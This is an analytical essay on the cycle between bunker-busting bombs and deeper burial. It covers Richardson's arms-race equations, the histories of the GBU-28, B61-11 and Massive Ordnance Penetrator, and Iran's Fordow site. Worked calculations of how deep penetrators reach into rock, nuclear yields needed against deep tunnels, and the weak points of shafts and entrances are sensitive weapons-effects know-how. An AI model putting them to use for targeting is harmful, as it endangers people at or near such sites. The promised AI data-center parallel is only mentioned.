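# Bunker-busting bombs, deeper burial and the prospect of a similar cycle over AI data centers

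## What makes burying targets and building penetrating bombs an action-reaction cycle?

Bunker-busting bombs bore into soil, rock or concrete before they explode. Armed forces build them because their rivals put command posts, missiles and weapons plants underground, where ordinary bombs do little damage. The heaviest conventional one in American service is the 30,000-pound GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP), which B-2 aircraft dropped on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025. Iran has kept building since then, under harder and deeper rock, and the United States is developing a successor bomb.

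Burying targets and building penetrating bombs form an action-reaction cycle if each side builds its new capability in response to the other's last one. Calling them a cycle is therefore a claim about causes, and it can be false even where the two sides' programs alternate neatly. If it is true, rivals might go through a similar cycle over the data centers that train advanced AI.

### Terms

Hardening means making a site more difficult to destroy, through burial, concrete, protected entrances or isolated networks. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, then American defense secretary McNamara (1967) briefly mentioned one example, 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers "carefully protected below ground."

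A penetrator is a bomb with a strong, narrow case that bores into the ground or into concrete before exploding. The hard part of the design is making a case that survives the impact. The benefit is that an explosion below the surface sends a much stronger shock through the ground than one above it, according to the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005). The American GBU-28 of 1991, which engineers made out of old gun barrels, is a simple penetrator.

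The National Academies describe a tunnel for short-range missiles with two entrances and 120 meters of overburden, the soil, weathered rock and limestone above its working area. An attacker could trap the missiles by collapsing both entrances, without damaging the room that holds them. This is called functional defeat, which means putting a site out of use through its entrances, air, power or cooling while its rooms stay intact. An American defense presentation, the *TB ACTD Breakfast Club Briefing* (2001), treated functional defeat as the only conventional option against tunnels, which it classed as invulnerable to physical destruction, unlike concrete bunkers.

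An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and outside networks. In an air-gapped factory, for example, the control computers connect to one another but to nothing outside the site, so a saboteur has to get a person or an infected memory stick inside. An air gap protects against hostile software roughly as overburden protects against bombs.

### McNamara's account and Richardson's equations

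The phrase "action-reaction" became famous through the same McNamara speech of 18 September 1967. Michael Krepon reprints the key passages in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) and calls the speech the best definition there is. McNamara argued that the United States and the Soviet Union shaped each other's plans, whatever either intended. He said a build-up on one side, or even a realistic prospect of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side."

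His example was missile defense. In the transcript in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he argued that if the United States put a heavy anti-missile system around the whole country, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it. The Americans would have paid for the defense and the Soviets for the extra missiles, and neither would be any safer. The parallel with burying targets and building penetrating bombs is close, except that here the defender digs instead of building an anti-missile system.

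In the same speech, though, McNamara also announced a smaller anti-missile system, supposedly against China. He complained of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, in which once a weapon works, pressure builds from many directions to buy far more of it than is prudent. Unlike an action-reaction cycle, this pressure can build without an adversary. McNamara had firsthand experience of it. In December 1962 he had advised President Kennedy to buy double the estimated requirement for strategic forces.

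Lewis Fry Richardson had put the first mechanism into mathematics half a century earlier. He was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to write down the causes of war as equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two rivals' stocks of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they grow. The terms ky and lx are the reactions, which make each side arm faster the more arms the other has. The terms −ax and −by are what Richardson called fatigue, which slows each side's growth as its own stock increases, because arms take money and effort. The constants g and h are grievances, which push a country to arm even against a rival that has no arms.

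The two quantities can be different kinds of things, as in Smith's historical example of an unequal race between castle design and siege trains. Here, let x be the meters of rock over a defender's rooms and y the meters of rock that an attacker's bomb can penetrate. k measures how quickly the defender digs in response to a better bomb, a is the burden of digging, and g represents every reason for going underground unrelated to that bomb, such as secrecy.

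Whether such a race settles depends on comparing ab with kl. Set both growth rates to zero. For any given y the defender comes to rest at x = (ky + g)/a, and for any given x the attacker comes to rest at y = (lx + h)/b. Now suppose the bomb's reach goes up by one meter. The defender's resting point goes up by k/a meters. The attacker's resting point then goes up by l/b times that, which is kl/ab of a meter, and the defender answers this in turn. So each full lap is kl/ab times the size of the one before. (In the equations both sides move continuously, not by turns, but the condition comes out the same.)

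If ab is greater than kl, that ratio is below one. The laps shrink, they add up to a finite total, and the race settles at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

If kl is greater than ab, each lap is bigger than the last and both sides' arms grow exponentially, at least when both grievances are positive. With k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 30, each lap is a quarter of the size of the previous one and both sides stop at 30. If k and l rise to 3, each lap is 2.25 times the size of the previous one and neither side can reach a stopping point. If kl equals ab, the two resting lines are parallel. With positive grievances they never meet, and arms keep growing at a steady pace.

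Bomb builders and bunker builders can therefore react to each other without escalating forever. They may stop at some depth, perhaps one that one side finds very expensive. Fatigue makes them stop, so the costs on each side matter as much as the hostility. One side may also react more strongly than the other. Smith borrows a principle from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs: the rabbit is under more pressure than the fox because it is running for its life, while the fox is running only for its dinner. A government that hides its most valued program under a mountain is arguably in the rabbit's position.

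Real arms races may not follow this pattern. Richardson was modest about his equations, which he thought described "what people would do if they did not stop to think." He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But Smith points out that a purely domestic process, such as self-reinforcing growth in the arms industry, can produce the same curve. Both rivals might also be responding to a third country. India and Pakistan provide better evidence of a stable action-reaction process from 1962 to 1997, though it seems to have broken down afterward. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited support for stable equations of this type.

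### The objection: weapons have other parents

Some scholars doubt that rivals drive one another's weapons programs much. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who considered the action-reaction scheme at least highly dubious and traced weapons to the inward-looking needs of national armaments policy, and Nils Petter Gleditsch, who listed many other explanations, from interest groups to technological imperatives. Congressman Les Aspin said on television in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy, and between offense and defense, and never with the Soviet Union.

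The best-known critic, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, disputed a somewhat different claim. The arms-race thesis of his day held that American planners always overestimated Soviet forces, built up to meet the imaginary threat, and so provoked a real one. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) checked this against 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defense secretaries had given Congress. A second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974), reported that Soviet deployments eventually exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 of the 51 cases and the top of the range in 42.

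Wohlstetter's logical point has held up better than his numbers. Even a correct estimate of a large threat does not determine the response, because a response may not be worth its cost. McNamara expected the Soviets to overwhelm a thick missile defense, so he declined to build one. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on continental air defense partly because the studies behind it underestimated future Soviet rockets. One can stretch the word "reaction" to cover doing less, or doing nothing, but then the action-reaction theory fits any history and becomes what Wohlstetter called a "portentous tautology."

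He only partly agreed with those who explain weapons by domestic politics. He granted that bureaucracy matters greatly in decisions to develop and buy arms, but he denied that it leads to ever-rising budgets, since many officials compete for the same money and bureaucracies tend to be sluggish. He preferred to describe the interactions as "muffled, lagged and very complex."

The arms controller Paul C. Warnke replied in 1975 that the superpowers were "apes on a treadmill," each copying the other. His main example, which his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), was missile defense. Soviet moves toward missile defense in the mid-1960s led the United States to build its own and to put several warheads on each missile to get through Soviet defenses. Moscow then began to take similar steps. The debate has continued because it concerns who is to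 blame for arms buildups. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which took up Wohlstetter's case again, complained that critics use the action-reaction idea to blame American programs for whatever opponents build next.

Both men can be right. Wohlstetter's evidence concerned forecasts, total budgets and total forces, and those totals can fall even if one weapon has provoked a particular counter-weapon. Penetrators and bunkers are that kind of pair. A penetrator has few uses other than attacking buried or heavily protected targets, so its development is almost certain to be linked in some way to what the defender builds. But a given bomb may have been built in response to a particular round of digging, or its builders may have wanted it anyway and then found a target for it.

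### Three tests

A bunker or bomb should therefore count as a reaction only if it came after the development it supposedly responded to, its builders cited that development as their reason, and they would not have built it otherwise.

The first test is easy to apply but proves little by itself. It should use the date of the decision, not of delivery. McNamara included potential actions, so a provocation that the builders could foresee also counts. The second test requires attention to who gave the reason and to whom. An internal request for a weapon is better evidence than a press release, and an enemy's account of why someone dug is weaker evidence than the digger's own.

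The third question matters most because it distinguishes Richardson's process from a domestic one that merely looks like it. Nobody can rerun history to answer it, but it helps to know whether a similar design already existed, whether the weapon had other uses, and whether work slowed when the threat went away. The count should also include provocations that drew no response, because leaving them out would make the link between action and reaction look stronger than it was.

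### Three earlier bombs

Britain's Tallboy (12,000 pounds) and Grand Slam (22,000 pounds), both designed by the engineer Barnes Wallis, were only partly a reaction to German bunkers. By 1941, before many of those bunkers were built, Wallis was proposing a ten-ton bomb that would explode deep in the ground. His first stated aim was to attack German industry by hitting coal mines, oil stores and dams. Officials rejected the idea but returned to it in 1943, and the German bunkers probably helped to get the bombs made. *Raytheon / Texas Instruments GBU-28 Bunker Buster* (Kopp, 2005) reports that Tallboys wrecked many key German bunkers in the last months of the Second World War.

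The GBU-28 is a much clearer example of this cycle. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American planners worried that many Iraqi bunkers would withstand the BLU-109, the penetrating warhead then in service. Reports described complexes 30 to 50 feet down under a two-foot slab of reinforced concrete. In October the Air Force asked for options and considered eleven, but it could have none of them ready before the war was likely to start. After the air campaign began, reports came in that some bunkers had survived direct hits.

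The development that followed was improvised. A former Army officer at Lockheed remembered a stock of surplus howitzer barrels, made of steel much like that of the BLU-109. Machinists cut and bored them into 13-foot casings, and technicians poured in the molten explosive by hand, from buckets. Kopp dates the decision to go ahead to 13 February 1991. On 24 February a test bomb buried itself more than 100 feet deep in the Nevada desert, and two days later another went through 22 feet of reinforced concrete on a rocket sled. On 27 February two F-111s attacked a bunker at Al Taji, near Baghdad. The first bomb missed, but the second hit, and smoke came out of an air vent seven seconds later. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Munitions History* gives 28 days for development and deployment, while Kopp gives two weeks, presumably because the two counts start at different points.

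The GBU-28 easily passes the first two tests. The third is less clear, because the Air Force was already studying harder-hitting weapons and would probably have had a heavier penetrator within a few years anyway. But it would not have built this particular bomb out of gun barrels in February 1991.

There are also signs that defenders responded by building into mountains. *The Threats Go Deep*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports what Major General Gary Curtin, head of the Pentagon's Defense Special Weapons Agency, told reporters in July 1997. He said other countries had concluded from the 1991 war that "cut-and-cover" bunkers, which are built in a pit and then buried, were no longer hard enough, and were building into mountains instead. This is plausible, but it is an American official's interpretation of other governments' motives. North Korea, for example, had tunneled into its mountains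 for decades before the GBU-28 existed.

Iraq's bunkers also influenced nuclear planning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Earth Penetrator Weapons*, the Air Force reportedly asked Los Alamos National Laboratory in late 1991 to study a very low-yield warhead to attack underground bunkers. The nuclear penetrator that the United States did field in the 1990s, the B61-11, has a different and more complicated origin.

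American nuclear penetrators date back to the Mark 8 bomb of 1952, and Sandia National Laboratories has run a penetration program since 1960, with more than 3,000 tests. The National Research Council reports that engineers finished a penetrating warhead for the Pershing II missile but shelved the design. For deep Soviet bunkers, the United States relied on the sheer force of the nine-megaton B53 bomb of 1962. It canceled a planned strategic penetrator in 1990 and an interim one, the W61, in 1992.

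FAS's *The Birth of a Nuclear Bomb* (2005), a history based on declassified papers, dates the start of the B61-11 to July 1993, when an Energy Department official urged the Pentagon to retire the B53 because it fell short of modern safety standards. Officials continued to give safety as the public reason, insisted that there was "no new mission," and left the bomb's ability to penetrate the earth out of their talking points for Congress. They also delayed formal approval until the 1994 elections had brought in friendlier committee chairmen. The Arms Control Association's *Air Force Deploys 'New' Earth Penetrating Warhead* (1997) reported that the Air Force received the first four conversion kits in December 1996, amid complaints that a new ability to destroy deep bunkers made the bomb a new weapon. Libya's suspected underground chemical plant became part of the public case in April 1996,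 when a senior Pentagon official connected it with the bomb. That was almost three years after the program began, so the plant cannot have been the reason it started.

The B61-11 thus followed the Soviet bunkers, but decades later. The National Research Council states flatly that its purpose was to keep certain deeply buried targets at risk, although the bomb's builders gave a different reason in public. The B53's safety problem might have forced its replacement or retirement anyway, but safety doesn't explain the new bomb's hardened steel case, which was meant for reaching buried targets. The case came from the W61, and the builders used forgings left over from that program, so they could produce a penetrator quickly once it was politically possible. Even so, the bomb did not go very far into the ground. By the end of 2001, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review conceded that the B61-11 could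 not survive penetration into many of the kinds of terrain where hardened underground facilities are located.

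## How deep can a bomb reach, and what stops it going deeper?

The MOP has no motor. It falls from high altitude, hits the ground at a little under the speed of sound, and keeps going until the ground stops it. How deep it gets depends on its weight per unit of frontal area, its speed, the shape of its nose, the strength of the ground, and whether the case and its contents survive the impact. The Pentagon did not allow changes to the warhead inside the B61-11, so that bomb could withstand only as much deceleration as the parts of the older B61-7 could, according to the National Research Council.

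### Young's equation

One of the most widely used ways of predicting penetration is an equation that the engineer C. W. Young first published in 1967, based on Sandia's test results. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, gives the latest version. For soil, rock and concrete, and for impacts at 61 meters per second or faster, it is

D = 0.000018 × S × N × (m/A)^0.7 × (V − 30.5)

D is the length of the bomb's path through the ground, in meters. V is its speed at impact in meters per second, m is its mass in kilograms, and A is its cross-sectional area in square meters, so m/A is the mass behind each square meter of cross-section. N is the nose coefficient, which is higher for longer and sharper noses. For the usual curved nose, N equals 0.56 plus 0.18 times the ratio of the nose's length to the bomb's diameter. It is about 1 for a sharp nose of this type.

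S stands for the penetrability of the ground, and softer ground has a higher S. For rock, Young calculates it as

S = 2.7 × (f × Q)^−0.3

where f is the compressive strength of an uncracked sample in megapascals, and Q is a rating of the rock's quality from 0.1 to 1, which falls as cracks and weathering increase. Cracks therefore matter about as much as strength does. A strong rock of 100 megapascals with almost no cracks (Q = 0.9) has an S of 0.70. If the same rock is highly fractured (Q = 0.2), S rises to 1.10 and a bomb goes 57 percent deeper.

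The equation is a fit to test data and doesn't follow from any theory of how rock breaks. The exponent of 0.7 shows this. Under simple geometric scaling, a bomb twice as large in every dimension would go twice as deep, and the exponent would be 1. Young earlier used 0.5 for soil and rock and 1 for concrete, but changed to 0.7 for all three after the concrete version failed to match new tests with very heavy, narrow penetrators.

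The equation assumes that the penetrator stays intact, follows a fairly straight path and hits at less than about 1,220 meters per second. Young puts the equation's own error at about 10 percent in repeated tests. The larger error comes from S, which for rock can be off by 20 percent with very good data and by a factor of two or more when Q is little better than a guess.

### The MOP and the "200 feet" figure

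The MOP has a mass of about 12,300 kilograms and a diameter of 0.8 meters, and a reasonable guess for its impact speed is 300 meters per second. Its cross-section is then 0.50 square meters and m/A is about 24,500 kilograms per square meter. Raised to the power 0.7, that is about 1,180. Multiplying 0.000018 by 1,180 and by 269.5 gives

D = 5.7 × S × N meters.

The coefficient is consistent with Young's original constant, which was in feet and pounds and converts to 0.0000181. The National Research Council uses 0.0000175, which would reduce the 5.7 to 5.6.

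The table below applies this to different kinds of ground, with N set to 1. The values of S for medium-strength rock, low-strength rock and silty clay are those the National Research Council used, and the rest come from Young.

| Ground | S | Calculated depth for the MOP |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rock, few cracks | 0.70 | 4 m |
| Medium-strength rock | 0.76 | 4.4 m |
| Concrete, default value | 0.9 | 5 m |
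| Low-strength rock | 1.3 | 7 m |
| Rock rubble | 2–4 | 11–23 m |
| Gravel, uncemented sand, very stiff dry clay | 4–6 | 23–34 m |
| Silty clay | 8 | 46 m |
| Moist to wet silt and clay, loose topsoil | 10–20 | 57–115 m |

In medium-strength rock, then, the bomb stops before its own length is underground, since it is a little over six meters long.

Press reports usually give a far larger number. *Iranian Underground Nuclear Facility May Be A Hard Target*, an article on the defense news site TWZ, reports that the U.S. military has publicly put the MOP's maximum depth at around 60 meters (200 feet), and that it is unclear whether the figure covers reinforced concrete. Young's equation gives 60 meters only if S is between 10 and 11, which means moist silt or clay, or loose topsoil. Concrete and solid rock have values around a tenth of that.

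In *Nuclear Bunker Busters*, an analysis in a personal newsletter, Schiff uses a different formula, the early nineteenth-century Poncelet equation, and also concludes that the Air Force's 61 meters must refer to soil. He notes that the available performance data for the MOP are extremely noisy.

So the 200-foot figure may well be true, but only for soft ground. Unless the material is named, a reader can learn almost nothing from it about a mountain. The figure's meaning has also changed as people have repeated it. In The Nightly's *Iran-Israel war*, an explainer from an Australian news site, a graphic's caption describes the MOP destroying "bunkers and lairs up to 60m underground," which turns the distance a bomb travels through unspecified ground into the depth of a room it can destroy.

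The calculated depth may be too low, but probably not by enough to make the figure for rock correct. The MOP's real speed may be higher than 300 meters per second, and the bomb may have penetrated deeper in classified tests than the equation predicts. But at 500 meters per second, which the National Research Council took as a reasonable maximum for a heavy penetrator dropped from high altitude, the MOP would still get only 7.6 meters into medium-strength rock. If S were also too low by a factor of two, the depth would be about 15 meters.

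A layer of soil over rock makes little difference to how far the bomb gets into the rock. If 10 meters of silty clay lay on top of medium-strength rock, the bomb would lose only about 35 meters per second of speed in the clay and then stop about 3.8 meters into the rock. It would reach a total depth of nearly 14 meters, mostly through clay.

### Why not a faster bomb?

According to the equation, the MOP would have to hit at about 3,750 meters per second to go 60 meters into medium-strength rock. That is three times the highest speed at which Young considers the equation valid, and the bomb would almost certainly break up.

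The reason is deceleration. An object moving at speed V that stops over a distance D decelerates at an average rate of V²/2D. For a MOP hitting medium-strength rock at 300 meters per second, the average is about 1,000 times the acceleration of gravity (1,000 g), and the bomb stops in about three hundredths of a second. In silty clay, the average is only about 100 g. Doubling the speed slightly more than doubles the depth, but it also quadruples the energy the ground must absorb, so the average deceleration nearly doubles.

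The National Research Council calculated how this limits a real design, a 411-kilogram nuclear penetrator that could withstand a peak deceleration of 10,000 g. It could hit silty clay at 1,500 meters per second, close to the highest impact speed in Sandia's records, and low-strength rock at 1,200. In medium-strength rock, the deceleration limit reduced the impact speed to 700 meters per second, and the penetrator reached a depth of only 3.7 meters. Strong rock therefore limits depth both by resisting more at any given speed and by forcing the attacker to use a lower speed.

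A penetrator bends as well as slows down when it hits a hard layer at an angle or a block of rock on one side. The National Research Council considers this unevenness in natural ground the greatest uncertainty in predicting how deep a penetrator will go and whether it will survive. Massive rock with few cracks is rare, and even deep soil can contain unexpectedly hard material.

More weight takes a bomb deeper only if the bomb doesn't also get wider. The study's best heavy penetrator, a 2,668-kilogram nuclear design, has slightly more mass per square meter of frontal area than the MOP, which weighs more than four times as much. Much of the MOP's extra weight therefore doesn't add depth, because it goes into a wider body with room for more explosive.

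### Damage below the point of burst

A bomb that explodes underground can collapse a room or tunnel below without entering it, because the explosion sends a shock through the rock. But the shock weakens quickly as it spreads over a growing area and loses energy crushing and cracking the rock.

An explosion's reach grows roughly with the cube root of its energy. If every length doubles, including the dimensions of the charge and its distance from the tunnel, the charge has eight times the volume and therefore eight times the energy, while the peak stress at the tunnel stays the same. Doubling the reach therefore takes eight times the energy, and tripling it takes 27 times.

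The National Research Council's calculations closely follow this cube-root rule. A 300-kiloton nuclear weapon exploding on the surface of granite produces a stress of at least one kilobar down to a depth of 125 meters, and a 1-megaton weapon does so down to 186 meters. A kilobar is about 1,000 times atmospheric pressure, and is roughly the stress that has an even chance of collapsing a modestly lined tunnel 10 to 20 meters wide. The energy increases by a factor of 3.3 and the depth by a factor of 1.5, which is the cube root of 3.3.

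The same rule gives a rough idea of the MOP's reach. The MOP carries about 2.4 tonnes of explosive, or about 1/125,000 of the energy of a 300-kiloton weapon, and the cube root of 125,000 is 50. In the study, a 300-kiloton penetrator produces one kilobar at a depth of 389 meters, so the MOP should produce the same pressure about 8 meters below its point of burst. The distance might be 11 meters, since the MOP would be deeper relative to the size of its explosion and would lose less energy to the air. These figures extrapolate a long way from a calculation about nuclear weapons, and chemical explosives behave somewhat differently, so only the order of magnitude deserves much trust.

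With this added to the bomb's own path, a MOP in medium-strength rock might threaten an ordinary tunnel about 12 to 15 meters down. The deep command posts and missile tunnels in the National Research Council's study were mostly 100 to 400 meters below the surface, and a few were at 500 or 700 meters. The council judged conventional weapons unlikely to be effective against targets that the penetrator cannot reach.

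### Hitting the same point again

If one bomb can't get through, a second might follow it down the same hole. The first bomb leaves rubble, which Young gives an S of 2 to 4, compared with 0.76 for medium-strength rock. So the second bomb meets much less resistance at first.

How much this adds depends on what happens to the rubble. Suppose it all stays in the hole, its S is 3, and each explosion breaks the rock only as far down as the bomb went. By Young's method for layered ground, the first bomb reaches 4.4 meters, the second about 8 and the third about 11. Each adds less depth than the one before because it has to pass through more rubble to reach fresh rock. However many bombs are dropped, none can get deeper than about 17 meters, which is as far as a MOP travels through such rubble alone.

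At the other extreme, each explosion might clear all the debris from the hole. Every bomb would then add the full 4.4 meters, and 14 bombs in a row would reach 60 meters. The actual depth is presumably somewhere in between. Explosions throw out some of the debris and crack the rock beneath, which would help the next bomb, but they don't leave a clear hole. Young also warns that cracks may affect a penetrator's path and survival even more than its depth, so a later bomb could turn aside or break.

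Repeated shocks don't add up, because each has passed by the time the next bomb arrives. A tunnel too deep for one explosion at a given point is also too deep for ten at that point, apart from any damage that builds up in the rock and the lining. But later bombs explode lower down, so their shocks start closer to the tunnel.

The bomb also has to explode at the right depth. The Air Force has tested a fuse that can detect rooms and floors on the way down and set off the bomb at the best moment. The Nightly says this would matter if commanders needed to strike one deep target several times, but it was unclear from that account whether the fuse was in operational use.

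Some smaller weapons put both blows into one warhead. In the BROACH design, shaped charges at the front go off first, and a second bomb follows through the hole they make. The National Research Council says this arrangement penetrates more than twice as far as a single warhead of the same weight and speed, but it would still penetrate only meters into hard rock.

### Nuclear penetrators

The National Research Council thought that conventional penetrators could dig at least as deep as nuclear ones, so nuclear weapons do not reach deep targets by digging deeper. It calculated that three nuclear designs would penetrate 3.7 to 7.5 meters of medium-strength rock, 11 to 19 meters of low-strength rock and 79 to 115 meters of silty clay. Allowing for rock that is easier to penetrate than expected, it raised the limits to about 12 meters in medium-strength rock and 30 in low-strength rock. The concluding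 chapter of its report gives lower maximums, of 7 meters in medium-strength rock and 70 in silty clay.

A nuclear weapon adds energy, and it gets most of the benefit of burial in the first few meters. At a depth of three meters, a 300-kiloton weapon sends as strong a shock into the ground as a surface burst of about six megatons. The study puts the advantage as equivalent to 15 to 25 times the yield. Going deeper adds comparatively little and makes the weapon more likely to break before it explodes.

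Even so, the reach is limited. The National Research Council found that a 300-kiloton penetrator landing within about 10 meters of its aim point had an even chance of collapsing a typical granite tunnel 350 to 400 meters deep. The depth for a 95 percent chance was about 250 meters, or 150 meters if the typical miss was 100 meters. The study's main stated limits are about 200 meters for 300 kilotons and 300 meters for one megaton. Very accurate weapons of less than 10 kilotons could threaten targets down to 85 meters.

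These limits fit the cube-root rule, so the rule can be used to estimate the yields needed at greater depths. A target at 400 meters would need about 2.4 megatons, and one at 700 meters about 13 megatons, well above the nine megatons of the old B53. This is why the study concluded that one or a few nuclear weapons could threaten many, but not all, of the known deep targets.

The true reach may be shorter. The committee assumed that the attacker knew the target's exact location and layout and that the weapon would arrive, penetrate and explode every time, assumptions it called unrealistic. The data on how tunnels fail came from just eight underground nuclear tests, only two of which were designed to test structures in granite. The committee also warned that estimates of the stress at depth might be wrong by a factor of two.

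No nuclear penetrator can go deep enough to keep its radioactive material underground. A 300-kiloton explosion would have to be about 800 meters down, in a carefully sealed hole, and a penetrator leaves an open hole a few meters deep. A nuclear strike would therefore cause casualties at any depth a penetrator can reach. For targets in or near cities, the National Research Council estimated between thousands and more than a million deaths and serious injuries, depending mainly on the yield. For remote sites, it estimated from hundreds at low yields to hundreds of thousands at high yields with unfavorable winds. The computer models behind these estimates were uncertain by about a factor of ten.

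Burying the explosion reduces casualties only because a smaller weapon can then produce the same shock. A penetrator a few meters down kills about as many people as a surface burst of the same yield. The study estimated that a penetrator would reduce casualties by a factor of 2 to 10 in cities and 10 to 100 in rural areas, compared with a surface burst 25 times as powerful. Warning people in advance, or waiting for the right wind, might reduce deaths from fallout by up to a factor of 100, provided that the wind was predictable and the warning didn't allow the enemy to prepare.

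### Why extra depth usually favors the defender

A bomb would need 2.7 times as much mass behind each square meter of its front as the MOP has to go twice as deep in the same rock at the same speed, because depth rises only with the 0.7 power of that ratio, m/A. A MOP enlarged equally in every direction to reach it would be 2.7 times as long and about 20 times as heavy, or 240 tonnes. A MOP that was only lengthened, with the same diameter, would weigh 33 tonnes and be almost 17 meters long. Schiff points out that neither the B-2 nor its successor, the B-21, could carry a bomb much larger than the present one.

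In medium-strength rock, all this would gain the attacker 4.4 meters of depth. A defender who hadn't started digging could cancel the gain by putting the room that much lower. Doubling the reach of the shock as well would take eight times the explosive, and the defender could cancel that by digging about another 10 meters down.

In a mountain, the defender may not need to dig downward, because a level tunnel gains cover as the slope rises above it. Under a 30-degree slope, each additional 100 meters of tunnel adds about 58 meters of rock overhead. At least in the physics, the attacker's "fatigue", in Richardson's terms, is much greater than the defender's. Iran seems to have understood this, since its newer site at Pickaxe Mountain is reportedly deeper than Fordow.

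The advantage is weaker in poor ground. In silty clay a MOP might travel 46 meters, so the bomb itself could reach a room at 40 meters, while the same depth of solid granite would be ample protection against it. A defender can choose a mountain with better rock, but not after committing to a site. Even strong rock can contain fractured zones that nobody finds until the tunnel reaches them.

Wide rooms are also weaker than narrow tunnels. The National Research Council reports that in the two nuclear tests in granite, every structure in an excavation five or more meters wide collapsed completely, while some very heavily reinforced small tunnels survived three to four kilobars of pressure. A defender who needs large halls for machinery therefore has to bury them deeper for the same protection.

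The clearest exceptions are shafts and entrances. A bomb that falls down an open shaft meets air instead of rock, so the thickness of the mountain hardly matters until the bomb reaches a bend, a plug or the bottom. American planners aimed at Fordow's ventilation shafts for this reason in June 2025. Entrances are vulnerable because they remain near the surface however deep the rooms are. A defender can add more entrances, put in bends and blast doors, or fill the entrances with earth before an attack. But people, air and power still have to get in, and another 100 meters of rock over the rooms doesn't protect the openings they use.

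## How did the United States come to build the Massive Ordnance Penetrator?

The Air Force was planning a bomb of the MOP's weight by April 2002, seven years before American intelligence was confident about what Iran was building at Fordow. The Iranian plant had more influence on how quickly the bomb entered service and how engineers modified it afterward than on the initial plans. Since June 2025, American officials have described the MOP as a bomb developed to destroy Fordow, but this is true of only part of the program.

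### A bomb without a particular target

The idea of a very large guided penetrator is older still. The Federation of American Scientists' *20,000 Pound Direct Strike Hard Target Weapon* describes an unfunded concept, apparently from the 1990s, for a satellite-guided bomb with dense metal ballast. The B-52 and B-2 would have carried it.

By 2002 the planned weight had risen by half, to 30,000 pounds. Cole (2002), in *Air Weapons*, reported that the Air Force planned a conventional bomb of that size, called Big BLU, for use against "hard and deep" targets. The Air Force claimed it could produce the bomb in four months if necessary, but wouldn't confirm speculation that slower work had already begun. Cole expected only the B-52H to carry it, since fitting it to each type of aircraft would cost millions. The Air Force later chose the B-2, whose stealth lets it reach heavily defended sites.

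The 2003 invasion of Iraq provided another argument for a bigger bomb. According to Scientific American's *Why This Is the Only Bomb That Could Destroy Iran's Nuclear Bunker* (2025), engineers who studied the bunker strikes found that smaller, older penetrators had not gone deep enough and had done limited damage. Big BLU came before these findings, but they may explain why serious work followed. The U.S. Air Force's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2015) dates the first tests to 2004. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which works against weapons of mass destruction, ran them with the Air Force Research Laboratory.

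In March 2007, DTRA exploded a MOP in a test tunnel at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Nobody dropped it. Technicians put the bomb in place beforehand, so the test showed what its 5,300 pounds of explosive would do to a tunnel, but not whether the bomb could get into one. DTRA's *First Massive Ordnance Penetrator Explosive Test Successful* (2007) put the cost of the technology program at $30 million and its goal as supporting the "potential acquisition" of such a weapon. The Pentagon had not yet committed itself to buying any. (The agency's release implies that the test took place on 19 March, while the manufacturer, Boeing (2007), gives 14 March.)

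That December, weapons specialists at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri hung a 20-foot mock-up in a replica of the B-2's bomb bay, according to Linch's *Future 30,000-pound bomb reaches mile stone* (2007). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* dates the first flight to 2008.

### What Iran was digging

Iran was already building Fordow under the mountain near Qom during these years. Satellite images contradicted its statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that construction began in the second half of 2007. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported the IAEA's finding that work began in 2002, stopped in 2004 and resumed in 2006.

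The dates may differ partly because they refer to different projects. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) suggested that Iran might have taken over an existing military tunnel, and placed the start of the enrichment plant itself between June 2006 and June 2007. Ten years later, *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) described documents Israel had seized in Tehran, which suggested that the tunnels were for enrichment from the beginning. The documents included a schedule under which work on a military enrichment plant was to begin in September 2001 and finish in March 2004. A progress report from the first half of 2002 put the plant at zero percent complete. The plans show a hall 250 meters long and 13 meters wide, with traps in the tunnels to catch blast and debris from bombs that hit the entrances.

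Israel was not a neutral source for these documents, but the entrances in the plans match those in satellite images. The documents are better evidence than Iran's 2007 date, which the images contradict even if one counts only the later phase of construction.

In an October 2009 letter to the IAEA, quoted by Inter Press Service, Iran said that growing threats of attack had led it to build "contingency centers" for various organizations. It said it gave one of these to its atomic energy organization so that enrichment could continue if someone bombed its main plant at Natanz. Albright and colleagues argue that Iran was also hiding a plant for making weapons-grade uranium. Both can be true, since rock protects a site from bombs and hides it from cameras. The blast traps are good evidence that Iran was worried about bombs.

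The depth of the halls is less certain. Firstpost, an Indian news site, traces the usual estimate of 80 to 90 meters to the Iranian documents that Israel took. That is 262 to 295 feet, so the "260 to 300 feet" in Scientific American and the "some 300 feet" in Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) may well be the same estimate converted to feet, and should not count as independent confirmation.

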